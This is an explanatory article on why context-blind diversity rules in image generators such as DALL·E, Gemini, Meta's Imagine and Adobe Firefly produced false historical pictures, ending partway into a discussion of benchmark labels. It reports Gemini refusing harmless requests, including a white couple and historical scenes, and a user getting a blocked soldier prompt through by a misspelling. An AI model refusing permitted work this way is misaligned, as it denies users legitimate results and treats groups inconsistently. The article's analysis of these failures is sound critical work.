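# Why context-blind diversity rules misfire on historically specified image prompts

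## What are diversity rules in image generators, and what problem were they meant to solve?

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, released in April 2022, brought the technology to wide attention. Later generators include OpenAI's newer models, Google's Gemini image models and the openly downloadable Stable Diffusion family. When a prompt asks for a person without giving a race or gender, these programs tend to draw the same few kinds of people. Developers have tried to correct this with diversity rules, meaning any instructions or techniques they add to make the generated people vary in race, gender or similar attributes.

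Such a rule can work as intended on a prompt like "a doctor". It is context-blind if it acts the same way regardless of what the rest of the prompt implies about the people shown. A context-blind rule produces false pictures for prompts like "a pope" or "a German soldier in 1943", where the subject already determines who belongs in the picture. Both the original problem and the rule's errors result from how a generator turns a prompt into an image.

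### From prompt to image

An image model works on numbers, so a component known as the text encoder first converts the prompt into an embedding: a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe what happens next in DALL·E 2. The system relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI had trained to give a picture and its caption matching embeddings. A network that they call the prior takes the caption and generates the embedding of an image that could go with it. Another network, the decoder, produces the pixels by diffusion: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. Two further networks enlarge the result from 64 × 64 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024. Writing $y$ for the caption, $x$ for the image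 and $z$ for the image embedding,

$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y).$$

The chance of getting a particular picture from a caption is the chance that the prior yields the picture's embedding, times the chance that the decoder turns that embedding into that picture. Both steps involve a random draw, which is why the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Ramesh and colleagues decoded one embedding repeatedly to show what varies. A clock in a painting appeared every time, while details the embedding had not captured changed from sample to sample. They also used guidance, a standard technique that makes samples more realistic but less varied.

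Many products use a language model to expand or alter the user's text before the image model receives it, a step known as prompt rewriting. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, typed "generate a banana" into DALL·E 3, the language model turned it into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background, and the image model worked from that paragraph. A developer can therefore change which people appear in the pictures by editing the text, without changing the image model. The alternative is steering, which pushes the image model towards an attribute during generation and leaves the user's words unchanged.

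### Why the model has to pick a race and a gender

A prompt can mention a firefighter without specifying gender or skin color, but a realistic picture of the firefighter's face will usually show a skin color and features that viewers take for a man's or a woman's. The prompt is underspecified for those attributes, so the model fills them in. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls this "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of "a doctor" who keeps coming out as a man in a white coat. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested four models with a prompt for a bride and groom at an open-air wedding. Every model drew a white couple, though the prompt didn't mention race.

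It helps to write the gap-filling down. Let $a$ stand for the attribute that the prompt leaves open, say gender. Then

$$P(x \mid y) = \sum_a P(x \mid a, y)\,P(a \mid y),$$

where $P(a \mid y)$ is the mix of genders that the model produces for this caption. Nobody chose that mix. It comes mostly from the training pictures, because, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* puts it, generative models try to match the distribution of their training data, "including any biases therein". If most of the captioned photographs of CEOs on the internet show men, the model will mostly draw men for "a ceo". The narrow range of people that a model draws for an underspecified prompt when no rule intervenes is its default skew.

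Developers can make the skew worse by accident. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data. To test the filters, it trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men. This may have happened because the filters cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. That difference probably arose because the data showed women in sexualized contexts more often and because the filters themselves were biased.

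OpenAI repaired this by reweighting the data. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving a dataset that is two-thirds cats. Counting every remaining dog twice during training restores the balance. Applied to the real data, the method reduced the changes in "man" and "woman" to about one percent each. But it could only restore the balance of the unfiltered data, which already favored male CEOs. OpenAI described that older bias as a difficult problem and left it outside the scope of the work.

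So the product shipped with the skew. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported in 2022, from OpenAI's documentation of the preview version, that the prompt "CEO" produced exclusively white-passing men in business suits. Stable Diffusion had the same problem. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) found that "a person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features, and that the model depicted software developers as white and male more often than they are in the United States. The model was therefore not just reflecting the makeup of the workforce.

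### The DALL·E 2 rule of July 2022

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make the people in DALL·E's images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. OpenAI applied it at the system level when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. Two days later, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) described the rule again, with "CEO" as the example.

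OpenAI did not give the starting point for its twelvefold figure. If the figure is a ratio of two shares, at most about 8% of users saw diversity before the change, since twelve times anything higher would pass 100%. The share afterwards could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly all. The figure also comes from prompts that OpenAI picked, and it measures whether people noticed diversity, not whether the diversity suited the prompt.

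The announcement did not explain the technique either, but users soon worked it out by giving DALL·E 2 an unfinished sentence about a sign. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for a stick figure in front of a text sign produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". The obvious explanation is that OpenAI's system had added words to the end of the prompt, and the image model rendered them as the sign's text. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images at the time rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt supplied it.

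An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. If a prompt described a generic person and left out gender or race, the system had DALL·E 2 add a certain race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population".

In the notation above, the rule replaces the learned mix $P(a \mid y)$ with a mix $q(a)$ that OpenAI chose. Because $q(a)$ does not depend on $y$, it is the same for a firefighter, a CEO and anyone else the rule reaches. The rule's effect therefore depends on which prompts it reaches, and OpenAI's statements give two different tests for that. One is that the prompt "does not specify race or gender", and the other is that it describes "a generic person". "A pope" passes the first test because it names no race, but a pope is hardly a generic person. An experiment by Andy Baio, recounted in *A Sign That Spells* (Offert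 and Phan, 2022), hints that the real trigger was cruder than either test. His prompt was just "a sign that spells", which mentions no person, yet DALL·E 2 returned people holding signs with words like "woman", "Africa" and "Asian".

Offert and Phan object to the rule on other grounds. They argue that it corrected the user instead of the model, because OpenAI was adding words to the user's prompt. They add that the model was making no statistical error, since it portrayed "with devastating accuracy" the whiteness that has dominated Western visual culture. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique a "sticking plaster" in New Scientist. These criticisms fairly describe a rule that edits prompts, but they don't show that the edited prompts produce worse images.

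Some evidence suggests that image generators produced rather little diversity. *Stable Bias*, a 2023 paper by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, compared portraits of 146 professions from DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion with US labor statistics. Women make up 47% of the workers in these professions on average. Among the figures that a captioning program described as male or female, only 20% were women for DALL·E 2, against 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the fifth of professions with the highest share of Black workers, 22% of workers are Black, but only 4.5% of DALL·E 2's images resembled images generated from prompts that explicitly asked for Black people.

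Months after the rule was introduced, DALL·E 2 was the most skewed of the three models. Luccioni and colleagues used its API and could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, so the rule may have been off, or on but weak. An image model may also ignore a word added to the prompt. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", they still got darker skin tones, now with blue eyes.

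### DALL·E 3 and the systems since

A year later, OpenAI found a default skew again when it tested an early prototype of DALL·E 3 with a small group of users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the people in the resulting images tended to be "primarily white, young, and female". With DALL·E 2, the complaint had been about male CEOs. The direction of a skew can evidently change between models or with what people ask for, so a correction built for one model may not fit the next.

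This time OpenAI applied the remedy through ChatGPT, where the language model GPT-4 already rewrote users' requests for DALL·E 3. OpenAI gave ChatGPT written instructions to describe people more diversely in those rewrites. The company said it did this deliberately for groups whose composition the prompt leaves open, and conceded that the results might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

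Those findings concern older systems, but the default skew persists. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 available in late January 2026. He used four prompts ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic") and generated 400 images per prompt and model, 3,200 in all. Face-analysis software classified more than 96% of the people as white. It classified 94% of Gemini's people as women and 71% of GPT's as men. GPT's results also varied with the wording, with men in 99% of the images for "a human being" and women in 73% of those for "someone". Software labels of race and gender are rough, but no plausible error rate would turn 96% into a balanced mix. Any diversity rules Google and OpenAI had in place at that point had very little effect on these prompts when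 they were sent through the programming interface.

Newer models have not steadily fixed the problem either. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran 20 occupations through four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of male figures went from 77.0% to 77.3% to 81.0%, then fell to 70.1% in the newest. In the second generation, 22% of the social workers depicted were women, compared with 82% of social workers in the US workforce.

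All four generations drew firefighters as men 94% to 100% of the time, and about 92% of US firefighters are men. So for the example OpenAI used in 2022, the default is close to the real workforce, while a rule weighted by world population would make about half of the firefighters women. Reasonable people disagree about whether that counts as a correction, because it depends on whether an underspecified prompt is a request for a typical member of the group or for any possible one. Still, a picture of a female firefighter is never false, because there are female firefighters and the prompt did not rule them out.

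### Two opposite errors

A prompt can fix an attribute either in words ("a Black teacher") or through its subject ("a pope"). Varying a fixed attribute is over-diversification, and it can make the picture false. Baum and Villasenor cite Meta's Imagine tool, which drew racially diverse Founding Fathers. Google's Gemini made the same kind of error with German soldiers of the Second World War, and in February 2024 Google paused all of Gemini's image generation of people.

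Under-diversification is the failure to vary an attribute that the prompt leaves open. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. The language model's rewritten prompts described tailored suits and office towers but never mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model used its default. The diversity rule apparently depended on wording, because the language model wrote "a diverse group" when asked for "a group of rich people" but not when asked for "rich people". Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures for the "group" version showed a range of skin tones.

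A developer can avoid showing too narrow a range of people by varying them in every image, or avoid inserting inappropriate demographics by never intervening, so a bad rule can score well on a test that counts only one of these errors. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for both, found that most image models avoid inserting inappropriate demographics but consistently fail to show the range of people that open prompts allow.

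## What went wrong with Gemini's pictures of historical people in February 2024?

The best-known case of over-diversification is Google's Gemini chatbot, which could draw people for only three weeks in February 2024 before Google switched that ability off. Google launched image generation on February 1, when the chatbot was still called Bard, according to its *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The feature used Google's Imagen 2 model. In the launch announcement, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, Google wrote that it had done "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the system produce harmful pictures.

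The first complaints to spread were about prompts with no historical setting. Robertson recounts in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", and showed the results of prompts like "generate a picture of a Swedish woman". Schoon mentions in *Google admits Gemini is ‘missing the mark’ with image generation* that prompts for Australian, American, British and German women all produced women with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, a product manager for Gemini, replied that such pictures were not incorrect. He was right about each picture, since all four countries have women of color. But a diversity rule is supposed to produce a range, and a set with only dark-skinned women lacks range just as an all-white set does.

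Users then tried historical subjects. One asked for a German soldier in 1943 and got a refusal, according to a New York Times report that the Bangkok Post reprinted. When he tried again with the misspelling "German Solidier", Gemini returned several people of color in German uniforms. A colleague of Robertson's got a similar result from the mobile app, with what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. When the technology site Engadget asked for "Popes throughout the ages" and "America's founding fathers", Gemini showed people of color in the roles (*Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*). GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* describes images of Native Americans in Viking dress. Robertson asked for a US senator from the 1800s and got three apparent women of color and an Asian American man. The first woman to serve in the Senate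 was white, and she served in 1922.

Nobody counted how often this happened, so the error rate is unknown. People with a complaint had picked most of the pictures that went viral, and the Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced them. The fault was real, since reporters could reproduce it without much trouble, but the results varied. On February 21, Robertson's own request for the Founding Fathers produced almost exclusively white men.

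On Wednesday, February 21, Google posted on X that Gemini's wide range of people was "generally a good thing because people around the world use it", but that it was "missing the mark here". On Thursday, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. On Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine and other businesses, published an explanation.

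### Two faults that need different repairs

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, named two faults. The first was over-diversification. The tuning meant to vary the people in the pictures failed to account for cases that "should clearly not show a range", which led Gemini to produce false pictures. The second was that the model had, over time, become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

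Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the first fault a few days later at a trade fair in Barcelona. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quotes him calling the feature well-intended but applied "too bluntly", which is close to a definition of a context-blind rule.

Gemini also refused some requests inconsistently. According to the New York Times report, it drew Chinese and Black couples on request but declined to draw white ones. It said it could not draw people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", although it had done so for the other couples. Engadget describes the same pattern with requests for "a glamour shot" of a couple, which worked for "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African" but not for "white". Robertson could not get an image of an American president from the 1800s. The Associated Press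 could not get images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. It ran those tests on February 23, after Google had paused pictures of people, which may explain some of these refusals. In one case, though, the chatbot gave the "trivialization of sensitive topics" as a reason.

Raghavan did not explain why the model had become more cautious. Models don't become more cautious on their own after training ends, so Google had presumably made some adjustment.

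To fix the first fault, a developer has to make the system work out which attributes a prompt determines before it varies anything. To fix the second, the developer has to recalibrate how the system classifies prompts as too sensitive to answer. Making only one of these repairs would leave the other fault in place and could even make matters worse. In the soldier case, the refusal had blocked an inaccurate picture until a typo got around it, so if Google had only loosened the refusals, more people would have seen inaccurate pictures of soldiers. If it had only corrected the diversity rule, Gemini would still have refused to depict a white couple.

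The refusals also stopped users from correcting the false pictures. Engadget got inaccurate pictures of popes and asked Gemini to make them historically accurate, but Gemini produced nothing.

A developer can avoid false pictures of the past by having its model refuse historical requests, but that makes the model useless to a history teacher who needs a picture of a World War II soldier. When GZERO Media asked OpenAI's DALL·E for an American soldier in that war, it refused, citing the sensitivity of the subject. It did draw American soldiers from World War I and earlier wars, but none from later wars.

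### Why the soldiers offended people

The soldier pictures caused more anger than a wrong hat or rifle would have, because showing a Black man as an ordinary German soldier puts a member of a persecuted group in his persecutors' uniform. A German law of May 1935 restricted military service to "Aryans". The Nazi regime applied its racial laws to Black people, and under a Gestapo program doctors sterilized about 500 Afro-Germans, including girls as young as eleven. In 1940 some German commanders separated Black prisoners from captured French units and had them shot.

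Someone who knew little about the period could also conclude from Gemini's pictures that the German army recruited people regardless of race. Robertson made the same point about the pictures of senators, which end up "erasing a real history of race and gender discrimination".

Historians have documented several Afro-Germans who served in the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces, so a user who asks for a Black German soldier of 1943 should get one. But the user who asked for "a German soldier" gave no sign of wanting a rare exception, and a set of pictures made up mostly of exceptions misrepresents the army.

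GZERO Media adds that an image model can reproduce the look of a Nazi uniform without understanding who wore it or what they did. A human illustrator would probably have stopped at the mismatch between the uniform and the person wearing it, but Gemini had no step that reliably caught it.

### What Google disclosed about the mechanism

Google disclosed very little. Raghavan said the feature was built on Imagen 2, Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and the Gemini app was separate from the company's underlying AI models. Google did not bring Imagen 3 to Gemini until August 2024, though some research papers name it as the model behind these pictures.

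"Tuned" could mean further training, written instructions to the language model, or steering inside the image model. Raghavan did not say which he meant, what mix of people Google was aiming for, or which prompts triggered the rule. OpenAI had disclosed more about its rule for DALL·E 2.

Most outsiders assumed that Google was rewriting prompts. The Decoder's *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies* (2024) said only that Google "appears to use" a mechanism like the one OpenAI used with DALL·E 3. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* stated rewriting as fact and blamed it for the refusals too, which doesn't match Google's account of two separate faults. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, wrote in Time that there was "likely a submodule" designed to show darker skin tones.

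Robertson's screenshot of the senators is the best public clue to whether Gemini rewrote prompts. The prompt didn't mention diversity, yet Gemini introduced the results as "diverse US senators from the 1800s", so the language model's reference to diversity evidently came from somewhere other than the user. This makes rewriting likely, but it doesn't prove that the word "diverse" reached Imagen 2.

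The most detailed account is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, which relied on unnamed people close to the project. In this account, Gemini recognized requests for pictures and passed them to a smaller language model that only rewrote prompts. Google had trained this smaller model on synthetic examples, which a third language model had produced under a diversity "preamble" several pages long. The smaller model would turn "Show me an auto mechanic" into a list: an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then drew the items on the list.

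Those steps would explain the soldiers, because a model that had learned to vary the ethnicity of a mechanic could easily do the same with a soldier. The account is plausible and fits the screenshot, but it remains unconfirmed. No named source backs it, and Solana's article is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies.

Solana also reports that people warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company "definitely messed up", but he instead blamed mostly a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). If Solana's sources are right, Google knew about the problem and launched anyway, and more testing alone would not have prevented it.

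John Carmack, a well-known software developer who works on AI, proposed remedying this kind of guesswork by having companies make public the "guardrails" they set up through prompts and filters, according to The Decoder.

### The same fault at Meta and Adobe

Reporters soon found similar pictures elsewhere. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) describes tests of Imagine, Meta's image generator in Instagram and Facebook messages, as late as March 1. Imagine did not respond to "pope" but drew Black popes when asked for a group of popes. It often depicted the Founding Fathers as a diverse group. "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women. "Professional American football players" produced only women, although Raghavan had given football players as an example of a prompt for which users may want a range of people.

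Imagine also blocked several words in Instagram, including "Nazi" and "slave". Meta did not immediately comment. PetaPixel reported in *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024) that by Monday, March 4, the same prompts produced more accurate founders, and football players who resembled those in an ordinary image search. The site suggested that Meta may have fixed the problem over the weekend, but a few randomly generated images are not enough to confirm that. If Meta did fix it, the speed would suggest that the problem came from a rule added on top of the model, because a weekend is enough time to edit some instructions but probably not to retrain an image model.

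Adobe's Firefly made similar mistakes. In *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) tried prompts like those that had embarrassed Google and got images of Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. He also asked for a comic book character of an old white man. Firefly drew one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. That prompt stated the character's age, race and sex, so Firefly needed no knowledge of history to follow it.

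Albergotti found that an Adobe customer had complained about this problem in May 2023. The customer was drawing a comic with an elderly white man in it, and Firefly kept offering a mix of ethnicities. The fault was on public record about nine months before Gemini's feature launched. Adobe conceded that the pictures Albergotti had obtained were "inadvertently off base", and added that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". That may excuse the pictures of Vikings, but it doesn't address the customer's complaint about the comic.

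### Was it anti-white bias?

Many critics took the pictures as evidence of hostility to white people. Elon Musk, who owned X and a rival AI company, called them the product of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", the Associated Press reported. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, blamed Google's culture, as did former employees who spoke to Block and Reingold (2024) for *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*.

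Google replied that its users come from all over the world and it wanted the feature to work for all of them. Platformer explains the reasoning: a chatbot usually doesn't know who is asking or whom they expect to see, so offering several different options raises the odds that the user will like one. This reasoning is sensible for underspecified prompts, but it doesn't apply to a user who asks for a white couple, because that user has already said what they want. Raghavan accepted this when he listed "a white veterinarian with a dog" among the prompts that should work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further in a memo to staff on February 27, writing that some responses had "shown bias" (Albergotti, *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, 2024).

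So Gemini did treat white people differently, at least in the refusals, but that doesn't show that anyone intended it to. Albergotti thinks that nobody at Google set out to draw Black Vikings and that an attempt to reduce bias went wrong. His tests of Adobe's Firefly support him. Firefly was trained on stock and licensed images, and he describes Adobe as a more traditional company that never had much employee activism. If Firefly drew the same soldiers, Google's peculiar culture can't be the whole explanation. A critic could still answer that both companies had the same priorities.

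Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Quartz, that his research had largely found the opposite of "white erasure". His finding is consistent with what happened at Google, where a rule meant to offset the default skew toward white people overcorrected. Mitchell argued in Time that the team had rightly foreseen the risk of drawing too many white people but had then applied a "one size fits all" approach without considering uses such as historical scenes.

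A context-blind diversity rule explains the soldiers and the popes, but it does not explain why Gemini refused requests for white couples and accepted requests for Chinese ones. Something in Gemini must have treated the word "white" as more sensitive than the word "Chinese", and Google never said what it was.

### The return of people generation

Google expected to fix the feature quickly. On February 26, Hassabis said he hoped to have it back within "the next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). Around the start of March, Brin said Gemini should already be "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". It isn't clear what "80% better" means, and the figure excludes cases Google had not thought to test.

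Google took six months to repair the feature. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement of its return to August 28, 2024. Pictures of people came back with the new Imagen 3 model, at first in early access, in English, for paying subscribers. Google's announcement, *New in Gemini*, lists the changes as "technical improvements to the product", better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and "clear product principles". The feature still did not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or any depictions of minors.

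The announcement did not mention historical accuracy or diversity. Google gave no test results and did not explain how Gemini would now recognize prompts that should not produce a range of people. Red teaming was not new, since Google had already reported it for Imagen 2 in February. The new model and the evaluation sets may well have solved the problem, but readers could not check this from the announcement.

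Users without a subscription waited even longer. Li, in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, noticed the feature on only some free accounts. *You Can Now Generate Images of People Using Gemini’s Free App* (2025) reports that most free users had it by February 2025, about a year after the pause began.

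## When does a prompt already settle who should be shown?

Raghavan gave a rough answer in Google's explanation of the Gemini pictures. He wrote that the system should follow prompts that name a type of person, such as a Black teacher, and prompts that place people in "particular cultural or historical contexts". A program can find the word "Black" in a prompt without any information about the world, but "a pope" contains no word for gender, so the program would need the information that popes have been men.

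Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) note in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that a short description fits many scenes, real or imagined. They propose that the picture keep whatever the description specifies. For everything else, a system can leave the picture as vague as the text, for instance by drawing stick figures, or produce a set of pictures that covers the possible readings. But a system can't freely choose every unstated detail. In their example, "a man counting money in a car", the look of the banknotes and the side the steering wheel is on depend on the country's rules, which aren't in the prompt.

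*GRADE* (2024), a method for measuring diversity in generated images, treats a caption as underspecified for an attribute only if the caption neither mentions nor implies it. OpenAI's 2022 test, that a prompt "does not specify race or gender", covers only explicit mentions.

### Six ways to fix an attribute

Explicit words are the easiest case, but each applies to one attribute of one person. In "A Black teacher with her students", "Black" fixes the teacher's race and "her" fixes the teacher's gender, but the teacher's age and everything about the students are left open. So it makes little sense to ask whether a prompt as a whole calls for diversity. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) avoids that question by pairing every prompt with a named factor of variation, such as color for "an image of an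 apple".

**The meaning of a word** can do the same work. An actress is a woman by definition, and so is a nun.

The Catholic Church's rules require a pope to be a man. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* states that "only a baptized man (vir) validly receives sacred ordination", and a pope must be ordained as a bishop.

The list of past US presidents settles their gender, because all of them have been men. No rule bars women from the office, so the next election could change that, and the list doesn't settle the gender of a president in 2050. It also leaves race slightly open, because Barack Obama is on it, but a prompt that specifies the 1800s settles race too, since every president in that century was white.

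**Naming a person** settles almost everything about who should be shown, although the facts about that person's appearance may be lost. The BBC's *How African popes changed Christianity* describes three Roman-era popes with North African origins: Victor I, Miltiades and Gelasius I. The historian Christopher Bellitto told the BBC that there is no way to know accurately what they looked like. "Pope Victor I" therefore refers to one man with one complexion, but developers cannot look up what that complexion was.

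A prompt that specifies a period and place usually implies a mix of people rather than one race or gender. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, tested image models on prompts like "A person listening to music in the 17th century". No single race or gender is correct for that person. For each activity and period, they had a language model estimate what percentage of people would plausibly have belonged to each race and gender, and compared the generated images with those percentages. They concede that they could not reliably establish a factual baseline for prompts this broad, and the estimates are only a coarse substitute.

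It helps to write the difference down. Let $t(a \mid y)$ be the target distribution, meaning the mix of values of attribute $a$ that correct images for prompt $y$ should show. The values that can appear at all are

$$S(y) = \{a : t(a \mid y) > 0\}.$$

An attribute is strictly fixed when $S(y)$ has one member, as with the gender of a pope. For the 17th-century listener, $S(y)$ has many members with unequal shares. A diversity rule that imposes its own mix $q(a)$ can then go wrong in two ways. It can draw a value outside $S(y)$, which makes that picture false. It can also draw only values in $S(y)$ but get their shares badly wrong, so each picture is possible but the set as a whole is misleading.

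### Four prompts, attribute by attribute

| Prompt | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| "a pope" | Male | Not fixed by the office, but past popes were overwhelmingly European |
| "German soldiers in 1943" | Male | Overwhelmingly white, with documented exceptions |
| "medieval European peasants" | Women and men | Mostly white, with shares that depend on region and century |
| "a firefighter" | Open | Open |

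A picture of a woman as pope contradicts Church law, but a picture of a Black man as pope doesn't, because the rule on ordination doesn't mention race. Many critics nonetheless treated every picture Gemini made of a pope of color as false. They do have some support from the historical record. According to the BBC, historians don't think that any of the 217 popes from Gelasius I's successor to Francis came from Africa. That record matters a great deal for Engadget's prompt, "Popes throughout the ages", which is about the past. It matters less for "a pope", which could also mean a future pope or one in a novel.

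The current pope's family history shows how unstable racial labels can be. The National Catholic Reporter reports that a genealogist found census records listing all four of Leo XIV's maternal great-grandparents as free people of color in Louisiana. His grandparents moved to Chicago around 1910 and passed for white, and his mother's birth certificate describes her as white. Axios' *How Pope Leo's Creole roots in New Orleans tell "an American story"* (2025) quotes the genealogist as saying that the family's "identifiers are all switched to white" after the move. Leo has since publicly acknowledged his African roots, as The Historic New Orleans Collection noted in September 2025. A picture of him should look like him, but anyone recording his race as a single word in a database would have to choose between conflicting records.

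The German soldiers would almost certainly be men. Germany resumed compulsory military service for men in March 1935, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *1935*. Their race is harder to settle, and the exceptions are discussed below.

The prompt "medieval European peasants" only partly settles who should be shown. About half of all peasants were women, so a set of images with only men is not diverse enough. "European" narrows the range of races but doesn't limit it to one. The Middle Ages lasted about a thousand years, and for much of that time Muslim rulers governed large parts of Spain, where some of the people working the land had North African ancestry. A prompt for peasants in Norway would allow far less racial variation.

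The prompt "a firefighter" specifies neither gender nor race, and the only dispute is the earlier one about how often women should appear. Small changes to the prompt can settle more of who should be shown. For example, "a firewoman" specifies gender, and "a firefighter in Tokyo in 1850" nearly settles race.

### Does a rare exception make an attribute open?

The German law of May 1935 limited military service to "Aryans", but a man drafted in breach of it was still a soldier. *Persecution of black people in Nazi Germany* mentions one such man, an Afro-German identified as Peter K., whom the authorities forcibly sterilized before the army drafted him. The Church's rule on ordination also excludes a group, but it leaves no room for exceptions, because under Church law the ordination of a woman is void and she would not be a priest.

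Larger exceptions came from outside Germany. Estimates of the number of foreigners in German service range from 350,000 to about a million. Many were Europeans, but the Indian Legion had up to 4,500 men, and the Turkestan Legion, recruited mostly from Soviet prisoners of war from Central Asia, had 16,000 in 1943. The Free Arabian Legion took Arab and African volunteers, many of them captured colonial troops. All the "Eastern Legions" of non-Russian Soviet citizens totaled about 175,000 men, including Georgians and Armenians whom many viewers would take for white.

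Whether these men fit the prompt depends partly on the word "German". An Indian volunteer served in the German army, but few people would call him a German soldier. A user who wants the Indian Legion will most likely ask for it by name.

Suppose, generously, that they all count and that one soldier in fifty looked visibly non-European. If a generator matched that share, the chance of at least one such soldier in a set of four single portraits would be

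$$1 - 0.98^4 \approx 8\%.$$

A context-blind rule that gave equal weight to four racial categories, only one of them white, would produce at least one non-white soldier in $1 - 0.25^4 \approx 99.6\%$ of four-soldier sets, and on average three of the four soldiers would not be white. The existence of the Turkestan Legion does not justify those proportions. Gemini also guessed poorly at who the exceptions were. The records support a Central Asian man far better than the Black man whom Robertson's colleague got, and they offer almost no support for the Asian woman.

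A rare exception adds a value to $S(y)$ with a very small share, which is a reason to draw it only when the user asks for it.

Some exceptions to the stereotype of a German soldier would still match it in an accurate picture. Werner Goldberg, whose father came from a Jewish family, served in the German army until 1940, and his photograph appeared in Nazi propaganda as "the ideal German soldier".

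### How DivBench labels its prompts

Anyone who wants to test image models has to turn these judgments into labels. DivBench, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond Overcorrection*, sorts its examples into four categories:

- no assignment, so that the pictures should show the full range (a farmer)
- words whose meaning implies the attribute (an actress)
- institutional or historical rules (a pope)
- well-documented groups from which one can reasonably exclude the missing attribute (US presidents, none of them women).

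These overlap with the ways of fixing an attribute described above, except that period and place have no category of their own. Of DivBench's 60 items, 20 are left open, 20 fix gender and 20 fix race.

The team checked the labels against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts. For the kings of France, a Wikidata query retrieves every recorded holder of the title and their gender. All of them are male, so the group gets the label "male". This method is sound for any office with a complete list of holders. It can't work for "medieval european peasant" or "viking", which are also on DivBench's list, because nobody kept a register of them.

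Several labels look reasonable. "Soldier" and "farmer" are open, while "medieval european farmer" has a fixed race, so the labels vary with period and place. Other labels are harder to defend.

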